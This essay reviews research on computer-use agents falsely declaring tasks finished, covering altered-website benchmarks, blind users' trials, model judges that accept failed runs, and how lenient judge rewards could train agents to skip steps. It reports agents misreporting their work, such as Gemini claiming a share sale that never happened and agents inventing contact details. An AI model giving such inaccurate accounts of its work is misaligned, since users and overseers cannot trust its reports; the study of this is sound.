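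On the Robinhood site, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell all shares of the worst-performing holding and use the proceeds to buy the best-performing one. Its first order failed with a server error, and the agent sensibly tried another order form. The site then returned a forged 200 and the status "pending". The agent treated this notice as confirmation, even though it showed that the sale was unfinished, and reported after 22 steps that it had sold all 92 shares and placed the buy order. No sale had gone through, and the run failed all eight checks on the server's data.

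### Results for nine agents

The researchers define a belief failure as a false completion in which at least one required change is missing, whether or not the agent claims success in words. They don't count runs in which the agent made every required change but also altered something it should have left alone.

| Agent | Passed, normal site | Passed, altered site | Runs declared finished that had failed | Belief failures as a share of all failures |
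|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4, text | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7% | 15.8% | 65% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1% | 13.1% | 66% | 27% |
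| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2% | 5.6% | 94% | 49% |

The last two columns cover altered sites only. The pass rates of the six text-reading agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. Each agent failed between 39.6% and 68.0% of the tasks on the altered site that it had solved on the normal one. Chance accounts for a little of this, since agents also solved some tasks only on the altered site (about 24 of the 519 for GPT-5.4-mini).

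The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts and differs from their headline figure that 75% of the six agents' failures were belief failures. That figure leaves out 250 failed runs, nearly all of which ended without a completion action after more than five steps. All 250 came from the two Claude agents, 110 from Opus and 140 from Sonnet. Including them lowers the share to 66% (1,380 of 2,091 failures), and to less than half for each Claude agent. The researchers also excluded 182 runs by the screenshot agents, for a total of 432.

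Many of the excluded Claude runs probably ran out of time. Opus and Sonnet were by far the slowest of the text-reading agents, with median run times of about 8 and 12 minutes, and only 27 of the six agents' 3,114 runs on altered sites hit the action limit. Higher limits might not have helped much. When the researchers repeated 36 failed Opus runs that had reached a limit, allowing 60 actions and 40 minutes, 28 failed again.

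In the fourth column, between 54% and 85% of the runs that the text-reading agents declared finished had failed, but this includes runs in which the only fault was an unwanted extra change. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared almost every run finished, and in about 40% of those runs a required change was missing. Most of its other wrong claims came from extra changes. Belief failures made up 89% of the classified failures on the patient portal but only 44% on Robinhood, where agents often altered something they should have left alone.

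### How much of this the alterations caused

On average, the six agents failed 44% of their runs on the normal sites and 67% on the altered ones, so about two thirds of the failures on altered sites would be expected without any alteration. The researchers classified only the failures on altered sites, so nobody can subtract the belief failures that would have happened anyway. The 75% describes how failed runs ended, not the share that a misbehaving website caused.

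The headline result for forged successes has a similar problem, because the six agents failed only slightly more often on these tasks than on altered sites as a whole (70% versus 67% of runs). Forged successes were the main alteration in 84 tasks, which accounted for 504 runs. Failure rates for individual agents on these tasks ranged from 62% to 94%.

Two smaller analyses give better evidence that forged replies lower pass rates. Pass rates fell by 51.5 points on tasks where the only alteration was a silently discarded change, and by 4.8 points on tasks where the only alteration was adding near-copies of the target. The two groups contain different tasks, so the researchers don't treat the comparison as proof of cause. They also varied the number of forged replies from zero to three on the same tasks, and the pass rate fell with each additional forged reply for all three agents they tested.

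The falls in pass rate don't show how much a visible "Saved" banner adds to the error. The researchers report no separate failure rate for the banner, and the version of the fault without it was more common. The benchmark includes both conditions needed for a controlled test, changes discarded with a banner and changes discarded without one, but each task had only one alteration, so no agent attempted the same task both ways.

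The researchers divide belief failures into "premature done" and "misleading success taken". The second is the largest category, with 1,134 runs among the six agents, but it doesn't measure how often agents mistake a visible screen element for a finished task. A run receives this label if the agent's last recorded thought contains one of ten words, including "saved", "added", "sent" and "done". An agent is likely to write such a word whenever it thinks it has finished, whatever the page displays.

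The researchers' example of the label is an agent that announced a successful order for a "Pro Edition" kitchen mat. The agent had chosen a near-copy of the right product, which would have been a mistake even if the page had shown no message. Only 354 of the failed runs had a forged success as their main alteration, so at least 780 of the 1,134 labels, or 69%, belong to runs with some other main alteration. Some of those runs also included forged replies, but many did not. The researchers consider the split between the two labels fragile and rely on the combined count.

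### Reading the page's text or its image

The screenshot agents more often got stuck. Without the excluded runs, 57% of their failures were action failures and 42% were belief failures. In an action failure, the agent typically repeated the same action at least five times in a row. Gemini and Opus account for most of the repetition. By contrast, two thirds of GPT-5.4's classified failures were belief failures, even when it worked from screenshots.

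These agents declared only 38% to 51% of their runs finished, but 65% to 94% of those declarations were wrong. For all three models, the screenshot version's "done" messages were less reliable than the text version's, although belief failures made up a smaller share of the screenshot version's failures.

The screenshot agents and the text-reading agents differed in more than the form in which they saw the page, so comparing them doesn't show that a page's text misleads agents more than its image does. The screenshot agents had to aim at coordinates, while the text-reading agents could name the element they wanted. The screenshot agents also didn't receive the page's address or the error message from their last action. Even on the normal sites, their pass rates were 21 to 51 points lower than those of the same models reading text, and they often failed before they reached a point where they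 might stop.

### How people did

The researchers also had people attempt 140 of the tasks, to check that the altered sites were difficult but not impossible. Four research collaborators split the tasks and tried each one twice, first with only the instruction and again immediately after a reset. On the first attempt, they passed 76.4% of tasks on normal sites and 66.4% on altered ones, a drop of 10.0 points. On the second, they passed 80.7% and 75.0%, a drop of 5.7 points.

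People's pass rate therefore fell about half as much as the agents' did on the first attempt, and a quarter as much on the second. The gap was larger on alterations that mainly require a user to check whether an action worked. On those, the human pass rate fell by 10 points and the text-reading agents' pass rates fell by 25 to 39 points, though the human figure is based on few tasks.

The human results are less reliable than the agents'. Different people did the normal and altered versions of each task, and their individual pass rates on the first attempt at normal sites ranged from 60% to 89%. When other people repeated 35 task versions, their pass or fail result matched the first person's in only 68.6% of cases. People also failed about a fifth of the normal tasks on their second attempt, which suggests that some instructions were ambiguous. The study reports people's completion times and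 browser event counts, but not how often they wrongly thought they had finished, so we can't tell from it whether people make fewer false completions in particular or fewer mistakes of every kind.

### Clicks that sometimes do nothing

BREAKINGWEB provides little evidence on ignored clicks, but a similar experiment does. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. In one condition, each click or text entry had a 35% chance of doing nothing. The share of task checkpoints the models reached fell fairly modestly, from 54.3% on the normal sites to 46.1% with the failing actions.

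The models did far worse in another condition, where a single click on certain controls only selected them and it took a double-click to carry out the action. This resembles the Word user's PDF export, where the agent chose the format but never pressed the final button. The models reached 26.2% of the checkpoints when the page gave no hint of the new rule and 31.3% when it displayed one.

Bai and colleagues also compared how many tasks agents claimed to have completed with how many they actually completed. The agents overclaimed even on the normal sites. In the worst condition they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so at least 81% of the claims were false. This ratio can rise even if agents don't claim success more often, because real successes became so rare. Most agents in the double-click conditions were visibly stuck. In about 96% of those runs, the agent immediately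 repeated an action, compared with 58% on the normal sites, and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row.

Computer science graduate students completed every task in every condition. The random failures raised their average from 7.0 to 10.3 steps per task.

### From altered websites to ordinary ones

Neither benchmark measures how often real websites misreport a result. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) had earlier tested agents with slow or broken connections, server errors and late-loading scripts, which studies of web traffic had found to be common. These faults usually leave a visible sign, such as an error page or a missing button, so an agent may be more likely to report them.

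*An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* offers a little evidence on how agents respond when a website misbehaves, from one person's tests on simple web pages. When the tester ended a login session halfway through a run by deleting its cookies, Mistral Small noticed that the login page had returned and reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. In 160 undisturbed runs of four tasks, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b falsely claimed success 91 times and never admitted failure.

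Real services sometimes return a false 200, at least when a program asks them for data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research databases that programs can query directly. Eleven of them responded to at least one plausible query mistake with a success code and a wrong result. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which inflated one count by a factor of 691. When the researchers planted faults like these in a test service, seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of runs, whereas they were right in 84.9% of runs with no fault.

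Other kinds of fault produce lower rates. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced nine types of fault into the files, databases and other tools that agents used, and 6% to 26% of the affected runs ended with a confident, made-up result. The rate depended more on the type of fault than on the model. Both studies left out web pages, and how agents handle a database that miscounts records is only indirect evidence of how they handle a shop's website that loses a return.

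How much such faults matter in everyday use depends on how common they are. Let $q$ be the share of tasks in which a website misreports a result, $r_0$ the share of completion claims that are wrong when the site works, and $r_1$ the share when it doesn't. If the agent claims completion equally often in both cases, the overall share of wrong claims is

$$(1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1.$$

On the altered sites, 54% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's claims to have finished a task were false. It failed 28% of tasks on the normal sites, so if it declared nearly every run finished there, as it did on the altered sites, about 28% of those claims were false. If one task in a hundred involved a misbehaving website, the overall share of false claims would still be about 28%. Unless such faults are much more common than that, most false claims will come from mistakes on working sites.

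In the one-person test, Llama 3.3 70B made a mistake of that sort. It logged in to a practice website and correctly noted that the "Logout" link showed the login had worked, but then clicked the link and logged itself out. The page now displayed "Login", and the agent reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." This happened in 34 of 89 runs, although the rate varied from 10% to 60% between sessions.

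When the tester placed three extra links at the top of the page, moving "Logout" from first position to fourth, the error didn't occur in any of 26 runs. The extra links only moved the harmful one out of the agent's way and didn't make the agent better at recognising that it had finished. Mistral Small never clicked "Logout" on the original page, where it was the first link. The tester couldn't extend the experiment because the provider has since withdrawn the Llama model from its service.

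## What happens when people use these agents

On a benchmark, a checker compares the agent's claim with the underlying state. In ordinary use, the person who asked for the task has to check, and they may have delegated it because the software was hard to operate. Three studies have examined agents working on tasks that people chose themselves. They show how errors reach users and what it takes to notice them, but they don't provide a rate of false completion.

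### Blind users at their own computers

Kodandaram and colleagues gave a desktop agent to eight blind people, aged 24 to 68, for three weeks. The unfinished PDF export in Word comes from this study. The participants used screen readers, which speak the contents of the screen or send them to a braille display. They installed the agent on their own Windows computers and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, most often Word and Excel.

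During the three weeks, the agent always ran on GPT-5. The researchers later repeated the same commands with four other models, opening a fresh copy of the application each time. Four annotators worked out which steps each task required and sorted the runs into completed, partly completed and failed. A partly completed run got at least one required step right but didn't finish the task. A failed run made no valid progress, produced a wrong outcome or got stuck in a loop.

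| Model | Succeeded | Partly completed | Failed | Required steps done in partly completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and all five models are behind today's best. Success also varied by application, with GPT-5 succeeding on 65% of commands in Calculator but only 35% in the note-taking program OneNote.

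With each model, about a third of the runs ended with the task partly completed. These runs are awkward for the user, because someone who checks only one of the requested changes may well pick one that the agent got right.

The study's 19.1% figure for termination failures (410 of the 2,148 partly completed attempts) includes both stopping too early and failing to stop, so it isn't a rate of false completion.

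The number of false completions could also be higher than the 410 recorded termination failures. If an agent changed the font to Arial, forgot the font size and declared the task done, the annotators might have recorded only a lost requirement, a label they gave to 481 of the partly completed attempts (22.4%). Other false completions could be among the 1,341 failed runs, for which the researchers give no termination figure. The 410 termination failures make up 6.5% of all 6,290 attempts.

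Kodandaram and colleagues describe missed commit steps, as in the PDF export, as a separate problem and don't count them. Agents made a similar error when working across applications. When asked to copy a chart from Excel and paste it into Word, they often completed only part of the task, such as copying the chart but never switching to Word. Failures to coordinate two applications accounted for 209 of the 3,489 unsuccessful attempts (6.0%).

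### The cost of checking without seeing the screen

The agent in this study played a sound after each action and another when it judged the task complete. The second sound reflects only the agent's judgment. A sighted user can often see at a glance that the footer is missing or off-centre, but a screen-reader user has to move to the footer with the keyboard, listen to its contents and check its alignment, which may take as long as inserting the page number by hand.

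A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a "done" message is false, $L$ the cost of acting on a false one and $v$ the cost of checking. If a check always finds the error in time, it is worth making when

$$v < pL.$$

If one in five of an agent's success messages is false and each undetected error takes ten minutes to fix, checking saves time on average only when it takes less than two minutes. A sighted user who can check in five seconds will do so every time and catch the errors. A blind user who needs three minutes to check will save time on average by accepting the message, but will end up with a wrong result one time in five. The blind user therefore loses far more time, even though the agent is equally unreliable for both.

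In interviews after the three weeks, participants said they wanted the agent to explain what an action had changed, and to confirm its assumptions before doing anything that was hard to verify or undo. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

Participants could also fill in a short survey about the outcome after each attempt. Comparing their answers with the annotators' labels would show how often participants believed an agent's false claim that it had finished, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

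### Tasks people did not hand over

The success rates describe only the tasks that participants chose to delegate. Some avoided delegating tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents, and some gave up on a type of task after repeated failures. For example, trouble with advanced formatting in Word led people to avoid similar edits in OneNote.

This selection probably makes the agents look better than they would on everything the participants needed to do, because the tasks people gave up on were ones the agent had failed. It also leaves out much of the work where a false report would do the most harm. The same selection affects the other four models' results, since they reran commands from people who had learned to avoid GPT-5's weak points.

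However, people learn only from failures they notice. A participant who never discovered that a file was unsaved had no reason to stop asking the agent to save files. Choosing which tasks to give the agent therefore reduces visible failures more than false completions.

The study also didn't record entirely natural use, because the researchers encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day across a range of applications. Participants averaged about seven and a half, and some of those commands may have been for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have delegated.

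### Complaints about web agents

Sighted users also run into errors that the agent doesn't mention. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people who had used agents such as OpenAI's Operator and Manus. One Reddit user reported that an agent had accidentally ordered two items without saying so. Another user asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. The agent also gave this user made-up LinkedIn details and email addresses.

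The double order went through with the wrong contents, like the faulty reimbursement report in *OSWorld 2.0*, so a genuine confirmation would help only if somebody read the quantity. The invented email addresses may not have come from misreading a screen.

Other accounts are closer to premature termination. One interviewee asked for a route, and the agent opened the Maps application and stopped immediately. Another described agents that skipped critical steps or got stuck partway through. Neither interviewee reported that the agent claimed success, and a user looking at an idle map can tell that something is missing.

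The user with the wrong flight dates wanted the agent to be "less 'definitive'" in its final responses when it wasn't certain. That would help only if the agent tended to be less certain when it was wrong. An agent isn't uncertain if it has taken a 14 on the screen as proof that a payment term was saved.

Many users protected themselves by watching the agent closely or requiring it to ask before sensitive actions. But watching can take more time than the task is worth. One Reddit user reported that an agent ran for more than two hours on a task that would have taken three minutes by hand.

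Zhang and colleagues did not design the study to measure how common these problems are. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and they kept only posts about things going wrong, so the 221 posts can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed. The accounts are also unverified, unlike the defects that Shao and colleagues reproduced from issue reports.

### Users as judges

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how agents perform on people's own tasks. Users wrote a task, then watched recordings of two anonymous agents attempting it on identical cloud computers. They voted for the better agent and marked each result as correct, partially correct or wrong. The researchers kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants. Across 12 agents, the share of runs marked correct ranged from 8.6% for GPT-4.1 to 52.3% for Claude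 3.7 Sonnet.

The agents could end a run with DONE or FAIL, or ask the user a question. The researchers released the recorded actions and the users' verdicts, so someone could count the runs that ended in DONE but that the user marked wrong. The leaderboard shows only the share of correct runs, not how the others ended.

Even that count would miss some false completions, because the users judged the runs mainly by what they could see, and an unsaved document can look correct in a recording. The researchers found a related problem with CoAct-1, an agent that runs code as well as operating the screen. Its code sometimes failed in ways the recording did not show. CoAct-1 had scored 60.1% on the repaired version of *OSWorld*, but users marked only 41.8% of its runs correct.

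Users can prefer an agent that didn't finish the task. In one published comparison, a user wanted every "challenges" in a document changed to "difficulties" and highlighted in red. The user marked both agents partially correct and preferred OpenAI's computer-use model. That model's published steps end when it clicks OK in the colour dialog, and they include no click on "Replace All", the button that would have made the changes. The steps don't show whether the model declared the task done.

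Another comparison shows an agent checking its work properly. The user asked the agent to password-protect a PDF and, in capital letters, to verify the encryption by reopening the file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet entered the password and got a notice that the security settings would take effect only after the document was saved. It saved the file, saw "(Secured)" in the title bar, closed the document and reopened it. The program prompted for the password, and the file opened after the agent entered it.

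Reopening the file tested the encryption directly, which reading the word in the title bar could not do. But the agent reopened it because the user had asked it to. The case shows that a model from early 2025 could carry out a good check on request, but not how often it would have done so unprompted.

### What agent makers disclose

In an earlier version of its documentation, *Computer use (beta)*, Anthropic warned developers that Claude "sometimes assumes outcomes of its actions without explicitly checking their results". The current page, written for a set of tools dated August 2026, has a similar warning. The repeated warning isn't evidence that newer models make the mistake as often as older ones, since companies tend to carry such advice forward and the warning includes no rate.

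Anthropic recommends having Claude check a screenshot after each step. It provides a prompt for this that developers can copy, which also has Claude state in one sentence what the image shows and try again if the step failed. For repeated tasks, the company suggests including screenshots of successful outcomes in the prompt. For the payment term, a developer could include a screenshot of the settings page after a successful save, which would give the agent something more specific to look for than a field containing 14.

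A product can also report completion too early when the model has made no such mistake. In Anthropic's sample code, the helper function handles only tool calls for screen actions, and the loop ends the task after any turn in which the helper handled no calls. If a developer adds a command-line tool but doesn't extend the helper to handle it, the loop will stop the first time Claude calls only that tool. The user would see a finished run although Claude was still working on the task.

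OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well its models follow the rules for asking the user before acting on a computer. The flagship model, Sol, scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other confirmations. These scores don't measure how often an agent mistakes an unfinished task for a finished one. Asking first can prevent an unwanted purchase, but it doesn't help a user who approves an order that the agent then fails to place and reports as placed.

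OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, for hallucination with two sets of factual questions. A model can answer such questions accurately and still be wrong about whether it saved a file.

The three user studies and these tests are not enough to work out how often deployed agents falsely report that they have finished. Makers are better placed to find out because they have records of real use. OpenAI already estimates how often a new model will produce disallowed content. It has the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then labels the results automatically. For Sol, it forecast about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies.

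Adapting this method to screen agents would be difficult. OpenAI left conversations with images out of that analysis, and screenshots make up much of a screen agent's record. Harassment is also visible in the reply itself, but a false "done" reads exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, the agent's maker would need to know what the user's file or the shop's database contained when the agent stopped, which the conversation log often doesn't show.

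## How well models judge finished runs

A model judge is a language or vision-language model that reads a trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. It usually cannot access the file or database that would show the outcome, so it has the same difficulty as an agent developer reading a conversation log.

Developers use models as judges because scripted checkers and human review don't scale. Someone has to write a checker for each task, and the checker needs the live computer, so it can't score recordings collected earlier. People can review recordings, but slowly. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) required about 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 runs.

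Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times and training makes the behavior in rewarded attempts more likely. Sun and colleagues calculate that even a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts.

### How a lenient judge could teach an agent to stop early

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the Save form. In 64 attempts, the agent presses Save 16 times and stops after typing 14 the other 48 times. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

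$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The reward $R_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts attempt $i$ and 0 otherwise. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. A checker that read the database would reward only the 16 saved attempts, and the agent would learn to press Save.

A judge that looks only at the form would accept all 48 unsaved attempts but reject four of the saved ones, because a confirmation box covers the field. Each unsaved attempt would score about +0.26 and the saved attempts would average about −0.77, so training would teach the agent to skip Save. If the judge accepted all 64 attempts, they would all get the same reward and the agent would learn nothing about saving.

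The experiments closest to this example are in *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025), which used rewards from a vision-language judge to train small screen agents. The researchers varied what the judge received, compared each version's verdicts with human labels on a sample of runs, and trained a separate agent with each version. They then tested the agents on *OSWorld* tasks in a browser, an email program and a media player. They didn't measure whether the agents began to stop earlier.

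| What the judge received | Accepted runs that had really succeeded | Real successes that it accepted | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, with four verdicts that had to agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

When given the agent's text, the judge accepted more real successes but also more failures, and the agent trained on its verdicts did slightly worse. The agent trained with the strictest judge did best, even though that judge rejected about half of the real successes and nearly 40% of the runs it rewarded had failed. The differences between the agents are small, and in the paper's main experiments one agent's success rate varied by about a percentage point between repeated tests.

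Those main experiments contain one possible sign of overconfidence. After training, the agent completed more of the feasible tasks in *OSWorld* but correctly reported failure on fewer of the 30 impossible ones, about 21 compared with 27 before, as calculated from the published success rates. Yang and colleagues suggest that rewards for failed runs may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task. They don't report whether the agent claimed success on the tasks it got wrong or ran out of steps, so these figures aren't a count of false completions.

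In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested a way for agents to learn without retraining the model. After each attempt at a task in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of shopping, classified-ad and forum websites, the agent read a verdict on its run and wrote notes for its next attempt. Its success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds when the verdicts came from the benchmark's checkers. With verdicts from an ordinary model judge, the agent soon stopped improving, presumably because an agent wrongly told that it has succeeded doesn't know it has a mistake to correct.

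The clearest evidence that false rewards can spoil training comes from robotics. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected high rewards from a vision-language judge without completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same problem with general-purpose judges such as GPT-5, which sometimes gave moderate scores to incomplete tasks because objects were close together or lined up. This is similar to giving credit for a form that has the right value but was never saved. However, these judges scored the robot while it worked, rather than judging a run it had declared finished.

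Training can affect when a screen agent stops. In *ProBench*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, UI-R1-E-3B, that never issued a completion action, even after finishing a task correctly. They link this to a lack of completion examples in its training. Another small model, GUI-R1-3B, issued one in 74% of its failed runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes keeping judges reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

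### Twenty-seven judges on the same runs

To test how reliable model judges are, Sun and colleagues collected runs on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. People wrote the tasks, and agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried them out. Three annotators then read every screenshot, stated thought and action in each run. All three agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

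The annotators marked a run as failed if the agent gave an answer it hadn't obtained or checked on the computer, even if the answer was right. But they worked from recordings, so they could have passed a run in which a save failed without any sign on screen. A judge that also passed that run would have been scored as correct.

The researchers tested 27 judges, giving each one the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Alongside accuracy, they report success recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and fail recall, the share of failed runs that it rejects. Suppose a judge reads 100 runs of the Save form, of which 40 saved the new term and 60 didn't. If it accepts 38 of the saved runs and rejects 45 of the unsaved ones, its success recall is 95% and its fail recall is 75%. Its accuracy is 83%, but it has accepted 15 runs that failed.

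The table shows six of the judges. The hard set contains 284 of the runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and about 70% of the 284 are failures.

| Judge | Accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Accuracy, hard set | Success recall, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
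| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy on both sets. On the full set, about 14% of the runs it accepted had failed. On the hard set, about half the runs it accepted had failed, and its accuracy was 69.7%, no better than rejecting every run. The average judge's accuracy on the hard set was 52%. The researchers chose the hard runs partly to expose this weakness, so judges should do better on a typical batch.

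Most judges were too lenient. Their most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors. Overall, they wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, though the ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges. A vision-language model sorted the errors into these categories, and people checked its work.

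Several judges accepted a failed run in which the task required the command "git status", which reports the state of a software project. The command never appeared in the terminal, but the agent described its work as if it had completed the task. In another failed run, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero, which did not match the source data. Checking whether the agent had saved the file would not have caught that error.

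### Do judges look at the screen?

If misleading screens caused most of the judges' errors, changing the screenshots should change many verdicts. Sun and colleagues tested this by altering one part of the input at a time.

| Change to the judge's input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
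| No stated reasoning, but actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No stated reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Running the same judge again, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, and choosing different screenshots had no more effect than that. Varying the number of screenshots from one to 16 also produced no consistent trend. Removing the text did the most harm on websites, where the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier.

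These tests compare different selections of screenshots. Every judge saw at least one, so the tests don't show how well a judge would do without images. The final screenshot alone may contain most of the useful visual evidence, in which case adding or swapping others would make little difference.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's own account of the run. Their results show that judges rely on this text, but not that it makes them lenient. The text includes a record of what the agent clicked and typed, which is useful evidence. Removing only the stated reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly, so on balance the reasoning helped. The averages don't show whether removing it made judges stricter, so that they caught more failures but also rejected more successes. Withholding the agent's text had that effect in *ZeroGUI*.

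The agent's own account of a run can't be the only reason judges are lenient. Andrade and colleagues showed their judges screenshots and a plain record of actions without that account, and the judges still approved many failed runs.

None of these experiments tested how an acting agent decides to stop. A judge reads a completed record that often ends with a claim of success, while an agent has to decide whether to make that claim. *WebCanvas* suggests that an agent that keeps its earlier reasoning in its history might rely on it in the same way, but these experiments don't show that it does.

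A judge can also repeat an agent's misreading of the screen. Suppose the agent sees 14 in the payment-term field, takes it as proof that the change was saved, and writes "the term is now 14 days". If the judge believes that sentence, it is relying on the agent's text, so changing the judge's screenshots would not reveal that the mistake began with the screen.

### What the final screen leaves out

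Some tasks can't be judged from the final screenshot alone. *ProBench* gives the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the results by price and picks the first, while another picks a mouse without sorting. Both end on a purchase-confirmation page showing a wireless mouse, so a judge that sees only this page would accept both runs. The evidence that the mouse is the cheapest was in the sorted results, which the second agent never opened.

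In a similar case from the benchmark's own runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to find the cheapest goggles in a shopping app. It scrolled through the page without sorting by price and decided it had found them.

*ProBench* gives its judge a description of each click as well as the final screenshot. One way of producing the description is to look up the label of the clicked element in the accessibility tree. Another is to ask a model to compare the screenshots from before and after the click. On tasks where the earlier steps matter, human reviewers found the judge's verdicts correct 89.7% of the time with the first method and 94.1% with the second. On tasks that can be judged from the final screen alone, the verdicts were correct 96.0% of the time. The paper doesn't report how a judge with only the final screen did on tasks where the earlier steps matter, so it isn't clear how much the descriptions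 helped.

Requiring the agent to sort is also a problem, because an agent might pick the cheapest mouse by luck. Andrade and colleagues found that when an agent was asked for the cheapest product and bought the first search result, a scripted checker accepted the run. A stricter judge rejected it because the agent had never compared prices, and this rejection was counted as an error. Whether it was one depends on whether the judge should assess only the purchase or also the agent's reasons for claiming that the purchase met the request.

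A visible element can also make a judge reject a successful run. In one case from *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), the task was to make the media player VLC fill the screen. The judge saw playback controls in the screenshot, took them as a sign that VLC was still in a window, and failed the run. It did not compare the size of the window with the size of the screen, as the benchmark's checker did.

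### Making judges stricter

Andrade and colleagues call the tendency to approve flawed runs "agreement bias". They tested judges on about 1,300 runs from VisualWebArena and OSWorld, and the judges caught 34% to 78% of the failed runs. The judges often wrote reasoning that excused the agent's mistakes.

The proposed remedy, self-grounded verification, has two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a successful run should involve. It then reads the run and compares it with that description. In the Save form example, the judge could write down that the agent must press Save, before the judge sees a form that looks finished.

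This method raised fail recall for every model, by 8 to 25 points, and usually lowered success recall by a few points. When a judge using it reviewed an agent's work before the agent stopped, the agent's success rate on VisualWebArena rose from 45% to 54%.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a more elaborate judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then searches the whole run for the screenshots most relevant to each one. It scores the run once from the actions and again with the screenshots, which helps expose claims by the agent that the screenshots contradict. In one shopping run, it detected that the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". It also checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart.

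Outside annotators labelled 106 web runs to test the Universal Verifier. It accepted 8% of the failed runs as successes, compared with 40% for an earlier judge, WebJudge, and 60% for the judge used by the WebVoyager benchmark. A good part of the difference comes from the underlying model, although the researchers credit their design. The other two judges ran on older models, and when they used GPT-5.2, as the Universal Verifier did, they accepted 26% and 28%. The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of the failures in another 140 runs, but the 8% is a better guide because its designers had used those 140 runs to develop it.

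The Universal Verifier also rejected 31% of the successful runs in the outside test, so it can understate an agent's success rate. WebVoyager's own judge passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. If the verifier made errors on these runs at the same rates as in the two labelled tests, the agent's real success rate would be about 50%.

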